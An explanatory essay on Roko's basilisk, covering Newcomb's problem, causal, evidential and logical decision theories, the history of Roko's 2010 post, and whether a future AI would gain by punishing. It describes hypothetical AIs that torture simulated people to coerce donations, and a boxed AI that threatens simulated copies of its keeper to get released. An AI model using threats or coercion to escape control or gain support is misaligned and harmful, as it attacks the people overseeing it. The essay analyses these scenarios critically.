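# Roko's basilisk: could a future superintelligence punish or reward people for what they wrote about it?

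## The worry and the ideas needed to judge it

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people who knew it might one day exist and did not help create it. A user called Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI. The name also refers to the basilisk of legend, a reptile that kills with a glance. The AI is a superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task.

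Someone may one day build a superintelligence. If that AI would prefer to have existed sooner, it would benefit from people in its past having worked towards it. It cannot reach back to them, but people alive now can think about what it would do, and if they expect it to punish those who didn't help, some of them may help out of fear. So the AI, on this argument, has a reason to be the sort of agent that punishes. The threat applies only to people who have heard of it, because nobody else can respond to it. Reading the argument would then put you at risk, and writing about it would put your readers at risk. In a gentler variant, the AI rewards its helpers, and might one day reward people for writing kindly about it today.

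The future does not affect the past, so most people's first reaction is that the basilisk cannot work. That objection is right about causation but does not fully settle the question. Since 1969, philosophers in decision theory, the study of which choice is rational given what the chooser believes and wants, have argued over whether a rational agent should ever care about a connection between its choice and a fact that the choice does not cause. Readers who know nothing of this debate will take the basilisk for a mistake about time, while a partial understanding of it may make the basilisk seem far more convincing than it should.

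### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle that started the dispute, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a standard version. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, and Soares wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of advanced AI. You stand in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already forecast your choice. Before going away, she put the million in box B if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both.

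| | She expected you to take B only | She expected you to take both |
|---|---|---|
| You take B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose causal effects are best. Nothing you do now can alter what is in box B. Let *p* be your probability that the million is already there. Taking box B alone is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes. Yudkowsky (2010) illustrates this argument in *Timeless Decision Theory*. Suppose box B has no back, and a friend standing behind it can see inside but cannot signal to you. Whether she sees a million dollars or an empty box, you will be $1,000 richer if you take both boxes than if you take only box B.

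Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. If you learned that you had taken only box B, you could be 99% sure that it held the million, so that choice is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. If you learned that you had taken both boxes, you could be 99% sure that box B was empty, so that choice is worth 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes only box B and usually leaves with $1,000,000, compared with the causal theorist's usual $1,000.

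The problem arises even if the predictor is far from perfect. The philosopher Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, worked out how accurate the predictor must be for the two ways of reckoning to disagree. With these sums, and if you value money in proportion to its amount, it must be right more than 50.05% of the time, which is slightly better than a coin toss. The threshold rises as the sure gain becomes a larger fraction of the big prize.

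The natural argument for taking one box is that people who do so do better. Causal theorists reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, that the set-up rewards irrationality, and that a person who takes one box and finds the million would have had $1,000 more by taking both. Some hold to this even when the predictor never errs. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that one can invent a puzzle to reward any silly rule, such as always picking the alphabetically first option. They deny that Newcomb's problem is like that, because the predictor responds only to what you decide, not to how you decide it.

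The two sides partly judge decisions by different standards. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, considers a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The critic holds that taking both is rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000, but admits that nearly everyone who irrationally takes one box ends up with a million. Yudkowsky and Soares think this admission concedes the argument, while the critic thinks it shows only who gets lucky with this predictor.

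The puzzle matters for the basilisk because the AI is in the position of the chooser, and a living person who tries to work out what the AI will do is in the position of the predictor. By the time a superintelligence exists, what people did before its arrival is as fixed as the contents of box B. Punishing them would use up resources the AI could otherwise keep, much as leaving the $1,000 behind gives up money the chooser could take. Lewis pointed out that any process that tends to match the choice can serve as the prediction, and his list of possible replicas of a chooser includes marks on paper and neurons firing in a brain. It is a separate question whether a human brain could hold an accurate enough replica of a superintelligence.

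### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy of yourself

A second puzzle, the prisoner's dilemma, has two choosers instead of a chooser and a predictor. Each player either cooperates or defects, without knowing what the other will do. Each gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the cooperator gets nothing. Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of you, in another room, thinking the same thoughts in the same order. Your winnings are as follows.

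| | Your copy cooperates | Your copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $10 | $0 |
| You defect | $15 | $1 |

A causal decision theorist defects, because your choice has no causal effect on the copy's, and defecting pays $5 more if the copy cooperates and $1 more if it defects. The copy reasons the same way, so you each get $1. An evidential decision theorist treats cooperating as excellent evidence that the copy is cooperating too. They therefore consider only the outcomes where both make the same choice, which pay $10 each or $1 each, so both copies cooperate.

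Lewis showed that the prisoner's dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem. Replacing "the predictor expected me to leave the thousand" with "my fellow prisoner left the thousand" doesn't change the decision. Lewis himself would have defected, however alike the two prisoners were. He also thought the equivalence answered the complaint that Newcomb's problem is too fanciful to learn from, since people face prisoner's dilemmas all the time.

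The copy need not be exact. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as you with probability *q*. Under evidential decision theory, cooperating is worth $10*q* and defecting is worth $15 − $14*q*, so cooperation wins once *q* passes 62.5%. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, suggest that cooperating seems prudent when the match is 90%. With the dollar sums above, that gives $9 for cooperating against $2.40 for defecting. How close the resemblance must be depends on the stakes. The threshold here is much higher than the one Lewis found for Newcomb's problem, because the temptation to defect is large compared with the gain from cooperating.

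### What logical decision theories add

So far EDT looks like the better guide, since the people who follow it end up with the money. It does worse when an act is evidence of a harm it doesn't cause. Yudkowsky imagines a gene that makes people fond of chewing gum and prone to fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum slightly protects against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die of an abscess; among people without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers do. Everyone is therefore better off chewing. But most chewers carry the gene, so learning that you chew is bad news, and a person who applies EDT literally won't chew. Some philosophers argue that a careful evidential theorist would chew, but by their own account the same defence leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

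Causal theorists chew the gum and take both boxes, while evidential theorists, on the plain reading, refuse the gum and take one box. Yudkowsky wanted a single rule under which you chew the gum and take one box. Theories that meet this demand are called logical decision theories. They share the idea that you should choose as if you were determining the output of your decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it.

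The idea depends on a difference between a gene and a predictor. Unlike a gene, a predictor works out what you are going to decide by following your reasoning or a good model of it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, yet if one displays 7336, you can be nearly certain that the other does too. They call this relation subjunctive dependence, and two physical systems have it when both compute the same function.

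Someone who reasons this way about Newcomb's problem imagines her reasoning leading to "take one box". In that scenario, the predictor's model of her reaches the same conclusion, so box B contains the million. She therefore doesn't treat the contents of the box as fixed when she chooses. She cooperates with her copy in the prisoner's dilemma for the same reason. In the gum problem, the gene contains no model of her reasoning, so she holds her chance of carrying it constant and chews the gum.

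Three members of the family come up in discussions of the basilisk:

- **Timeless decision theory (TDT)** is Yudkowsky's first version. It starts from the diagrams of cause and effect that causal theorists use and adds the result of the agent's computation as an item of its own, on which both the choice and any accurate prediction of it depend. The agent still picks one act at a time, given what it has learned so far.
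- **Updateless decision theory (UDT)** comes from Wei Dai, who first described it in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. An agent that follows it picks the best overall plan for responding to whatever it might observe, judged by the beliefs it held before observing anything, and then keeps to the plan.
- **Functional decision theory (FDT)** is the later account by Yudkowsky and Soares, written for academic philosophers. The agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output of that function would bring about the best outcome.

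Counterfactual mugging shows why anyone would want to go as far as UDT. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he pays you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid the $100 on tails. Being someone who pays is worth $4,950 on average before the toss, but once the coin lands tails, paying just loses you $100. A UDT agent pays anyway. *Updateless Decision Theory* describes CDT and EDT agents as seeing the value of agreeing if asked in advance, but refusing when the time comes.

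### Policies, precommitments and threats

The UDT agent chooses a policy, a rule that fixes what it does in every situation it might face. An act can be the best one available at the time and still belong to a bad policy. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a case of extortion. A researcher can perfectly predict an automated stock trader by reading its source code. He has also written a virus that would cost the two of them at least $150 million each, and he will release it only if he is quite sure that the trader will pay $100 million to stop it. Once the virus is out, paying costs less than refusing, so a trader built on CDT would pay. The researcher predicts this and releases the virus. He never makes the demand of a trader whose policy is to refuse, because he can predict the refusal.

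Precommitment means binding yourself in advance to an act you may not want to carry out when the time comes. It narrows the gap between the theories because even a causal decision theorist can see a reason to do it. If you could irrevocably resolve to take one box before the predictor examined you, your resolution would cause her to put the million in, and Yudkowsky notes that every decision theory approves of making such a resolution. Resolving to give up gum has no similar benefit, because no resolution can change your genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar compromise, in which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box even though taking one box is irrational. For the causal theorist, though, the binding has to come before the prediction. Followers of FDT say they don't need to bind themselves and can simply act as they would have wished to bind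 themselves to act.

The two copies who cooperate in separate rooms have made a sort of deal without communicating. This is an example of acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents who cannot affect each other but who each predict what the other would do. Its hostile counterpart, acausal blackmail, is a threat that works only because the victim predicts it, since no message is sent. The basilisk argument describes a threat of this kind, from an AI that does not yet exist to people who may die before it exists.

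A threat can work just because someone foresees it. Suppose a man opens a shop on a street where a gang breaks the windows of anyone who does not pay. Nobody has asked him for money, but he leaves an envelope of cash by the till in his first week because he can predict what will happen if he doesn't. This is still ordinary cause and effect, because the gang already exists, he has seen the broken glass, and each new broken window frightens the next shopkeeper. The basilisk would have to influence people before it exists, when nobody has seen it punish anyone, and its later punishments could not frighten them in time.

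### How philosophers divide

Many people find the answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but they disagree about which answer is right. Nozick, who favoured taking both boxes, put the puzzle to friends and students and reported that they split almost evenly, with many on each side thinking the other side silly. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), Martin Gardner described the problem in his *Scientific American* column in 1973, and the readers who replied favoured taking one box by five to two. Isaac Asimov was among those who chose both, as an assertion of free will.

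Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers in many countries, 39% of the 1,071 who answered the question accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31% towards one, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. Most of the rest were undecided or gave some other answer. A further 714 respondents skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

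Specialists are far less divided. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a commentary on the same survey by a convinced one-boxer, reports that 73% of the 48 decision theorists who answered favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. The commentator calls the specialists "astonishingly wrong". The group is small, but the margin is too wide to be due to chance.

These figures give some reason to doubt the basilisk, because the argument depends on an AI giving up a sure gain for the sake of something already settled, and most specialists think a rational agent would not do this. The reason is limited, because some philosophers favor taking two boxes but reject CDT, and a machine may not choose the way the respondents think a rational agent would. People who favor taking one box need not accept the basilisk either, since the argument requires much more than one-boxing.

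### The questions to settle

To judge the worry, a person has to answer roughly the following questions, in this order:

1. What did Roko's post argue, step by step, and how do later versions differ from it?
2. Once the AI exists, would it gain anything by punishing people for what they had failed to do?
3. Would an AI follow a decision theory on which such a punishment makes sense? The answers that present-day AI models give to Newcomb's problem have some bearing on this.
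4. If the threat were real, should a person give in to it, or would a policy of refusing take away the reason for making it?
5. Can a person living now and a future superintelligence know enough about each other for the prediction to carry any weight?
6. How much should a very small chance of a very large punishment count, when one can equally imagine an AI that punishes the opposite behaviour?
7. Does the version that promises rewards stand up any better?
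8. Which effects of writing about AI are ordinary causal ones, through the text that developers use to train their systems, and do any of them depend on the basilisk argument?
9. Should people discuss the idea at all, given what followed when Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post?

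## Setting out the argument: Roko's 2010 post and its later versions

Roko wrote for a narrow audience of people worried about existential risks, dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Some of them gave money to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the earlier name of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Roko was an intern. The institute wanted someone to build a safe superintelligence before anyone built a dangerous one, so its supporters could easily come to believe that every dollar they kept for themselves meant lives lost. The basilisk argument grew out of a complaint about how this belief affects donors' private lives.

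### The donor's dilemma

In *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, posted on 22 July 2010, Roko argued that people who give a great deal to charity lose more than money. The benefit spreads thinly over billions of strangers, who never notice it, while the losses fall on a few friends, partners and children, who notice and retaliate. Friends find the donor weird, and potential partners keep away. Roko took this reasoning from public choice theory, in which economists explain why small groups with a lot at stake tend to defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake.

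His evidence was mostly personal. His relations with his family had worsened, and the partner of someone important in the existential-risk movement had pressed that person to do less. He also cited psychology experiments in which thoughts of romance made men spend more on conspicuous luxuries and made women more helpful in public but not in private, though he admitted that the experiments were weak evidence. He accepted that a person could give away 5% of their spare income and live well, so the dilemma was for people who thought they ought to give nearly all of it.

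### What Roko wrote the next day

On 23 July 2010 Roko posted "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". Yudkowsky deleted it within hours, but copies survive. Beth Singler's scholarly article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* cites one that RationalWiki kept. RationalWiki is a sceptics' website hostile to LessWrong, and its article *Roko's basilisk* gives the fullest account of the post.

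Roko supposed that someone succeeds in building the AI that the institute hoped for, a superintelligence with the goal Yudkowsky had proposed. That goal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), is whatever humanity would want if it knew more and reasoned better. About 150,000 people die every day until the AI exists, and it could have saved many of them, so it has a strong reason to want to exist sooner. It might therefore have precommitted to punish everyone who knew about existential risks and gave less than 100% of their disposable income to reducing them, because donors who foresaw the punishment would give more.

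So the people in danger were the ones already helping. Roko imagined a future of "fun and plenty" for those who had ignored the problem and a living hell for perhaps the less generous half of those who had worked on it. He called this unjust, but "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being.

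A donor might decide to give more to escape punishment, but Roko thought the AI would be even more likely to want to punish someone who reasoned like that. According to the reference article on the basilisk at the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, his reason was that people who have thought about the argument have a better chance of simulating the AI in their heads.

The same article reduces the mechanism to two characters. Alice lives before Bob, who is a computer program. She knows his code exactly and is certain that someone will run it one day. The code makes Bob do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she has not. Alice therefore seems forced to pay an agent who does not exist yet and has never contacted her. If Bob followed causal decision theory, she would know that he wouldn't waste resources rewarding or punishing a choice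 she had already made, and she would keep her money. The example is coherent, but Alice has the complete program and a guarantee that it will run, and no donor in 2010 had either.

Roko's way out was the "billionaire trick". It relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Roko reasoned that if you buy a lottery ticket, some version of you wins. If you have firmly resolved to give all the winnings to AI research, that version becomes an enormous donor, and you have kept your side of the bargain for the price of a ticket. In nearly all the other branches your partner has nothing to complain about, so the trick would also lighten the altruist's burden. Roko answered "sure" when a commenter asked whether he was really doing this.

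The trick creates no money, even if many-worlds is correct. Your average gift across the branches is the chance of winning multiplied by the prize, which in an ordinary lottery is less than the price of the ticket. An AI that wanted people to give everything they could would have little reason to accept a couple of dollars instead.

### An objection that became a demand

Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI based on CEV, because he thought it might behave like this. He was not urging anyone to obey it. In the comments he proposed replacing CEV with something that "can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers" (x-risk is short for existential risk). Another commenter remarked that people who expected torture would sooner storm the institute with pitchforks than send it money, and Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. The lottery ticket makes his purpose less clear,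 since only someone who expects the AI to exist needs an escape from it.

Many retellings reverse Roko's conclusion. According to the Alignment Forum, RationalWiki's editors had trouble following his reasoning and thought he was promoting Yudkowsky's programme. Because LessWrong had banned the subject, their account was the main source for several years. *Roko's basilisk* still presents the argument as a reason to fund AI development. It likens the argument to Pascal's wager, which says you should live as a believer because God might reward or punish you forever.

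The two readings share most of their steps but differ over whether the AI is inevitable. If people can still choose what to build, the threat is a reason for AI designers to change their plans and build something else, as Roko said. If the AI is coming anyway, as in the popular version summarized by RationalWiki, that option disappears, and the only safe course for every reader seems to be to help with money or work.

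### Where the parts came from

The idea of blackmail by an AI predates Roko's post. Stuart Armstrong, another LessWrong contributor, had published two posts on related threats earlier that year. In the first, dated 2 February 2010, an AI locked in a box tells its keeper that it will create several million conscious copies of him, each in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago. If a copy refuses to release the AI, it will torture that copy for a thousand subjective years. It then asks the keeper how sure he is that he is outside the box. Roko's argument does not use this doubt about whether you are a copy. Unlike the AI in Roko's argument, Armstrong's already exists and can state its threat.

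The post of 10 March is closer to the basilisk. It describes a model of blackmail that Yudkowsky had presented at a workshop on decision theory. A baron can reveal his affair with a countess. If he does, each of them loses 100 units of well-being. If she pays for his silence, 10 units pass from her to him. The baron considers which tactic to commit himself to, assuming that the countess will correctly foresee his choice and respond in her own best interest. If he would keep quiet whatever she did, she pays nothing and neither gains or loses. If he would talk whatever she did, she again pays nothing and both lose 100. She pays only if he would talk unless she paid, so he commits himself to that. He never has to carry out the threat, so it doesn't matter how much doing so would hurt him.

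This works because the countess takes the baron's tactic as given and chooses her best response to it. If she were committed to never paying, he would gain nothing by threatening her. Roko's version in effect puts the baron in the future and the countess in the present. According to *Roko's basilisk*, people at the institute were already discussing something similar by July 2010, and Roko wrote that one of them had had terrible nightmares about it.

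A reader compared Roko's post to David Langford's story "BLIT", in which an image kills people who look at it. LessWrong users called the post "the Forbidden Post" for some months, until a user called cousin_it wrote "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011.

### The argument in numbered premises

In its popular form, the argument needs all of the following premises. The right-hand column gives the question that tests each one.

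| | Premise | Question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone will build a superintelligence that would prefer to have existed sooner. | How much should a very small chance count? |
| 2 | What people do now can bring it about sooner. | How much should a very small chance count? |
| 3 | People now can foresee how it will treat them, and what they foresee depends on what it will really do. | What can the AI and a living person know about each other? |
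| 4 | The AI can find out who knew of it and what they did, and can harm them, or a copy of them that they should care about. | What can the AI and a living person know about each other? |
| 5 | Some people who expect the punishment will help because of it. | Should a person give in to the threat? |
| 6 | Being an agent that punishes gains the AI more than the punishing costs, and its values allow it. | Would punishment gain the AI anything? |
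| 7 | The AI follows a decision theory on which it carries out the punishment even though the past is fixed. | Which decision theory would an AI follow? |
| 8 | No other AI is about as likely to punish you for helping this one. | What about AIs with opposite demands? |
| 9 | The expected punishment is worse than the cost of helping, so you should help. | How much should a very small chance count? |

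Roko's own argument needs something like premises 2 to 7, but he treats the AI in premise 1 as a design that people can still reject.

The novelist Charles Stross has attacked premise 2. If a simple AI improves itself repeatedly until it becomes a superintelligence, present-day humans will have played only a remote part in the result. In a remark quoted in *Roko's basilisk*, Stross compares blaming them for the delay to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee her descendants. This is a good objection to the fairness of the punishment, but Roko had already conceded that the punishment was unfair. The premise requires only that a person's help makes some difference to when the superintelligence arrives. That is plausible for someone who funds or builds the early system, but much less so for someone who has only read about it.

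Premise 4 raises a disputed question about personal identity. An AI can do nothing to people who died before it existed, so in most retellings it punishes simulations of them. Yudkowsky holds that an accurate copy of your mind would be you, not just somebody very like you. If you disagree, you may still think it horrible to torture the copy, but the torture would not be a threat to you. Even then, the premise could still apply to anyone who is alive when the AI arrives.

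The ability to copy people also weakens the AI's reason for wanting to exist sooner. *Roko's basilisk* points out that an AI that can rebuild people well enough to punish them could presumably also rebuild those who died before it could save them. Their deaths, which were a large part of that reason, would then be a much smaller loss.

### What triggers the punishment, and where writing comes in

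Retellings disagree about what a person has to do to incur the punishment. The answer determines whether it matters what anyone writes.

In the bluntest version, the AI punishes everyone who did not help. A character in the television comedy *Silicon Valley* decides to work on an AI because he reasons that "our digital overlords" will punish those who didn't help them take power. Punishing people who had never heard of the AI would be pointless even by the argument's own standards. Writing is one possible kind of help under premise 2. For example, an article might persuade an engineer to work on AI.

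The standard version restricts the punishment to people who knew about the argument and did not help. Roko's criterion was a little different, since a donor who knew about existential risks was a target even without having met the basilisk argument. Under either criterion, writing about the AI is not an offence. Writing is relevant to premise 4, as evidence of what you knew and perhaps as material for building a copy of you. *Roko's basilisk* reports that some LessWrong users tried to work out how to erase traces of themselves so that no future AI could reconstruct them. But someone who read the argument and never wrote about it would be just as guilty, only harder to identify.

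Other people imagine an AI that punishes its opponents. A reader's comment on LessWrong's *Roko's Basilisk* describes it as "torturing those that oppose it". In this version, a hostile article could itself be the offence, and it falls under premise 2 because it might delay the AI. Roko's argument gives no reason to expect punishment for hostile opinions in themselves, because his AI aims to exist sooner and an insult that changes nobody's behaviour does not delay it.

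The same point applies to praise. Another comment on the LessWrong page proposes an AI that rewards its builders and tortures people who envisioned it without building it, but those rewards are for building. The website Metavert's *Roko's Basilisk* page closes with a joke, assuring all future superintelligent entities of its great respect and asking them to update its file. Someone who meant this seriously would have to explain why an AI would reward compliments that did nothing to create it.

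Spreading the idea could count for or against a writer. If a frightening article about the basilisk leads more people to expect punishment, more of them may help, so the AI might regard the article as a service. A persuasive refutation may lead fewer people to help, so the AI might count it against the writer, even though it spreads knowledge of the argument just as widely. Both kinds of writing affect premise 5 because they change how many people act on the threat.

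Most of the concern about spreading the idea has been for readers, though. Commenters complained that Roko's post had made the AI more likely to punish them, and Yudkowsky rebuked him for possibly giving future AIs a motive for blackmail. They accused Roko of endangering other people, which does not imply that the AI would single out the writer.

People can easily mix these versions without noticing. Someone who worries about a rude remark they once posted usually takes the claim that an AI has a reason to punish from the standard version, and the claim that the remark matters from the version about opponents. But the reason to punish in the standard version does not automatically apply in the version about opponents.

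### Common misstatements

Roko's argument relies only on what people expect the AI to do, but some accounts make it sound like time travel. *Roko's basilisk* opens with an AI that might "retroactively punish" people and later describes it as "reaching back" into its past. Readers can check a retelling by supposing that nobody had thought of the AI before its creation. Roko's AI would then have no reason to punish anyone, but a machine that could change the past could still influence what people did.

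A second mistake is to describe the AI as spiteful. The Conversation compares the basilisk with Pascal's wager and writes that both bets "assume a vengeful Almighty", and Slate's 2014 article on the basilisk refers to an "evil machine overlord". Roko's AI is supposed to be the one humanity gets if everything goes well, and it punishes people to save lives. Yudkowsky replied that an AI which tortured and blackmailed people could not be called friendly, because most people's values condemn both. His reply casts doubt on premise 6, but it does not change the motive Roko described. One test for spite is whether helping the AI would keep you safe. The computer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" tortures people because it blames humanity for its existence, so helping to build it would do little to protect you.

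The evidence that LessWrong believed the argument is weaker than the claim's popularity suggests. A few months after the post, an anonymous RationalWiki editor wrote of the forum's members, "Yes they really do believe that." According to the Alignment Forum, most commenters had rejected Roko's reasoning, and later writers who repeated the claim cited no evidence except the moderators' behaviour. IFLScience added to the confusion by joining Roko's sentence about the colleague with nightmares to Yudkowsky's angry reply, as though Yudkowsky had written both.

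Some people did take the idea seriously. Michael Anissimov, who had been the institute's advocacy director, wrote in 2013 that it was foolish not to. RationalWiki's editors received emails from distressed readers, and *Roko's basilisk* also reports a 2016 survey of LessWrong's wider community. Of the 1,606 people who answered a question about whether the basilisk had ever made them anxious, 8.8% said yes, another 11.8% said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 79.4% said no. The respondents chose to take part, so these percentages may not hold for the whole community. A person can also be anxious about an argument without accepting it. Anyone who says the forum believed in the basilisk should therefore be able to name people who accepted the argument, not just people who were frightened by it or wanted others to stop talking about it.

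## Checking whether punishment would gain the AI anything

The most common objection to the basilisk argument is that the punishment would come too late. By the time the AI exists, people have already given whatever help they were going to give, and hurting them cannot make it exist any sooner. According to the Alignment Forum, commenters on LessWrong raised this objection to Roko at the time. Yudkowsky, writing on Reddit in 2014, called it the most blatant obstacle to the idea, because the AI would use resources and gain nothing.

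The objection is decisive against an AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) and has not committed itself in advance to punishing people. Punishment would use resources and cause nothing the AI wants, so the AI does better by leaving people alone, whatever they did in the past and however much it wanted to exist sooner. Anyone who expects a CDT agent can work this out in advance, so they have no punishment to fear that would push them to help.

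Roko wrote that the AI might have "precommitted" to punish, and the economist Thomas Schelling had explained long before why a threatener would want to do that. Schelling (1956) observed in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a person who threatens to do something that would hurt both sides has no incentive to do it, either before the event or after. He does have an incentive to bind himself to do it, because the threat is what gets results. In Schelling's example of binding, a man wants a house that is worth $20,000 to him. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so a seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

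The buyer has to place his bet before the seller decides. The AI cannot commit first in this way, because it cannot bind itself before it exists, and by then the people it wanted to influence have already made their choices. Schelling remarked that the best defence against a threat is to do the forbidden thing before anyone makes the threat, because the other side then has no reason to retaliate or to commit itself to retaliating. Everyone who failed to help build the AI has likewise done the forbidden thing before the AI could threaten them.

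A CDT agent could still punish people in some circumstances. Its builders might program it to do so, but then they would be the ones making the threat, and other people could find out and stop them. A weak early AI might threaten living people to get more computers, which is ordinary extortion. Schelling noted that people sometimes carry out a threat at a loss so that others will believe their later threats. A superintelligence might conceivably try to frighten the living by punishing those who hadn't helped it. But it could frighten them more directly by punishing people who disobey it now, and it has no reputation to protect by carrying out a threat it never made.

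### Why the objection fails against some agents

The objection fails in the case of Alice, who can read the program of the future agent Bob. Suppose she can leave him $1,000, and it costs him $10 to do something she would hate. If his program never punishes her, she keeps her money. If it punishes her unless she pays, she pays, and Bob gets the $1,000 without having to spend the $10.

Suppose Bob uses a logical decision theory. To predict him, Alice has to follow his program through to its conclusion, so she in effect has a copy of it in her head. Bob knows this, so he treats his conclusion as the copy's conclusion too, just as you might when playing the prisoner's dilemma against your own duplicate. If he decides to punish, so does the copy, and Alice pays. Bob's choice does not cause her to pay, but both result from the same computation.

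Yudkowsky wrote that most arguments against defecting in the prisoner's dilemma also count against the claim that the basilisk must fail because the past is fixed. So a person who would cooperate with their own copy cannot dismiss the basilisk just by saying that punishment comes too late. They need a different objection, for example that nobody can read a superintelligence the way Alice reads Bob.

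But if Bob's plan works, he never punishes anyone. He has to decide whether to spend the $10 only when he finds that he has no money, which means that Alice either misread him or read him correctly and refused. An agent that takes account of what it has learned would see at this point that the threat has failed. To punish her anyway, Bob must keep to the plan that looked best before he learned anything, like a follower of updateless decision theory who pays $100 after losing a coin toss. The AI in the basilisk argument must have learned at least one relevant fact, that it exists.

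### The sum before and after creation

A calculation shows how much depends on that fact, though its figures are only illustrative because nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that the AI's chance of being created is 0.500 if it would never punish anyone, and 0.501 if it would punish people who didn't help and enough people foresee this. Existing is worth 1,000,000 units to the AI, not existing is worth nothing, and punishing reduces the value of existing by *c* units.

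Before the AI exists, a policy of never punishing has an expected value of 0.500 × 1,000,000, or 500,000. A policy of punishing has an expected value of 0.501 × (1,000,000 − *c*), or 501,000 − 0.501*c*. The AI therefore gains 1,000 − 0.501*c* from a policy of punishing, which is positive if *c* is less than about 1,996. Once the AI exists, its chance of existing is 1 whatever it does. It has 1,000,000 if it leaves people alone and 1,000,000 − *c* if it punishes them, so it loses *c* by punishing them.

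Here are the results when punishing costs 100 units.

| | Never punish | Punish | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before creation, if some people respond | 500,000 | 500,949.9 | +949.9 |
| After creation, if some people responded | 1,000,000 | 999,900 | −100 |
| Before creation, if nobody responds | 500,000 | 499,950 | −50 |
| After creation, if nobody responded | 1,000,000 | 999,900 | −100 |

People who think the punishment comes too late and people who find the basilisk convincing can agree on all of these numbers. They disagree about which of the top two rows should guide an AI that already exists. This disagreement no longer matters if nobody responds to the threat. The chance of creation then stays at 0.500, the gain from threatening is zero at both times, and the AI only loses by punishing, so no decision theory can make the punishment worthwhile.

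The threat could also turn people against the project. One of Roko's commenters, whom *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* identifies as Gerard, expected threats of torture to produce a mob with pitchforks instead of donations. If this opposition lowered the chance of the AI's creation to 0.499, the policy would lose 1,000 units, even before counting the resources used to punish anyone.

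The baron who blackmailed the countess in Yudkowsky's model never had to carry out his threat, because it worked. The threat in this example raises the AI's chance of existing by only one in a thousand, so it presumably doesn't sway most people. In almost every case where the AI comes to exist, many people will have ignored its threat, and its policy requires it to punish them all. Schelling wrote that a threat cannot be too large as long as people believe it, since nobody carries out a threat that succeeds. That reasoning doesn't apply to an AI whose threat usually fails, because it must use more resources both to punish more harshly and to punish more people.

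The most the AI can give up to carry out its threat without losing overall depends on how strongly people respond. If *p* is its chance of creation without the threat, *d* is the increase the threat brings and *V* is the value of existing, the limit is *dV*/(*p* + *d*). If *d* falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the limit drops from 1,996 units to about 2. Such a low limit does not rule out punishment by itself, because a superintelligence might be able to simulate people using very few resources.

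### The older dispute over failed threats

Long before Roko's post, philosophers were arguing about whether it is rational to carry out a threat that has failed, mostly because of nuclear weapons. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) describes a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate, because leaks or spies would probably expose a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent civilians and might produce enough fallout to destroy the human race. Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. He added that a rational and good person could not form this intention simply by deciding to, because people cannot rationally intend to do something they see conclusive reasons not to do.

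Kavka later devised a puzzle that raises the same difficulty without a war. Gauthier (1994) retells it in *Assure and Threaten*. A wealthy scholar, skilled at reading people, will put a million dollars in your bank account at midnight if he believes you sincerely intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The payment doesn't depend on whether you drink it. Kavka thought drinking could not be rational, because by morning it would bring you only the illness. Gauthier thought it was rational, because people who would refuse in the morning cannot form the intention at midnight, and so miss out on the million. The puzzle closely resembles Newcomb's problem, with the scholar as the predictor and drinking the toxin as the equivalent of leaving the $1,000 behind.

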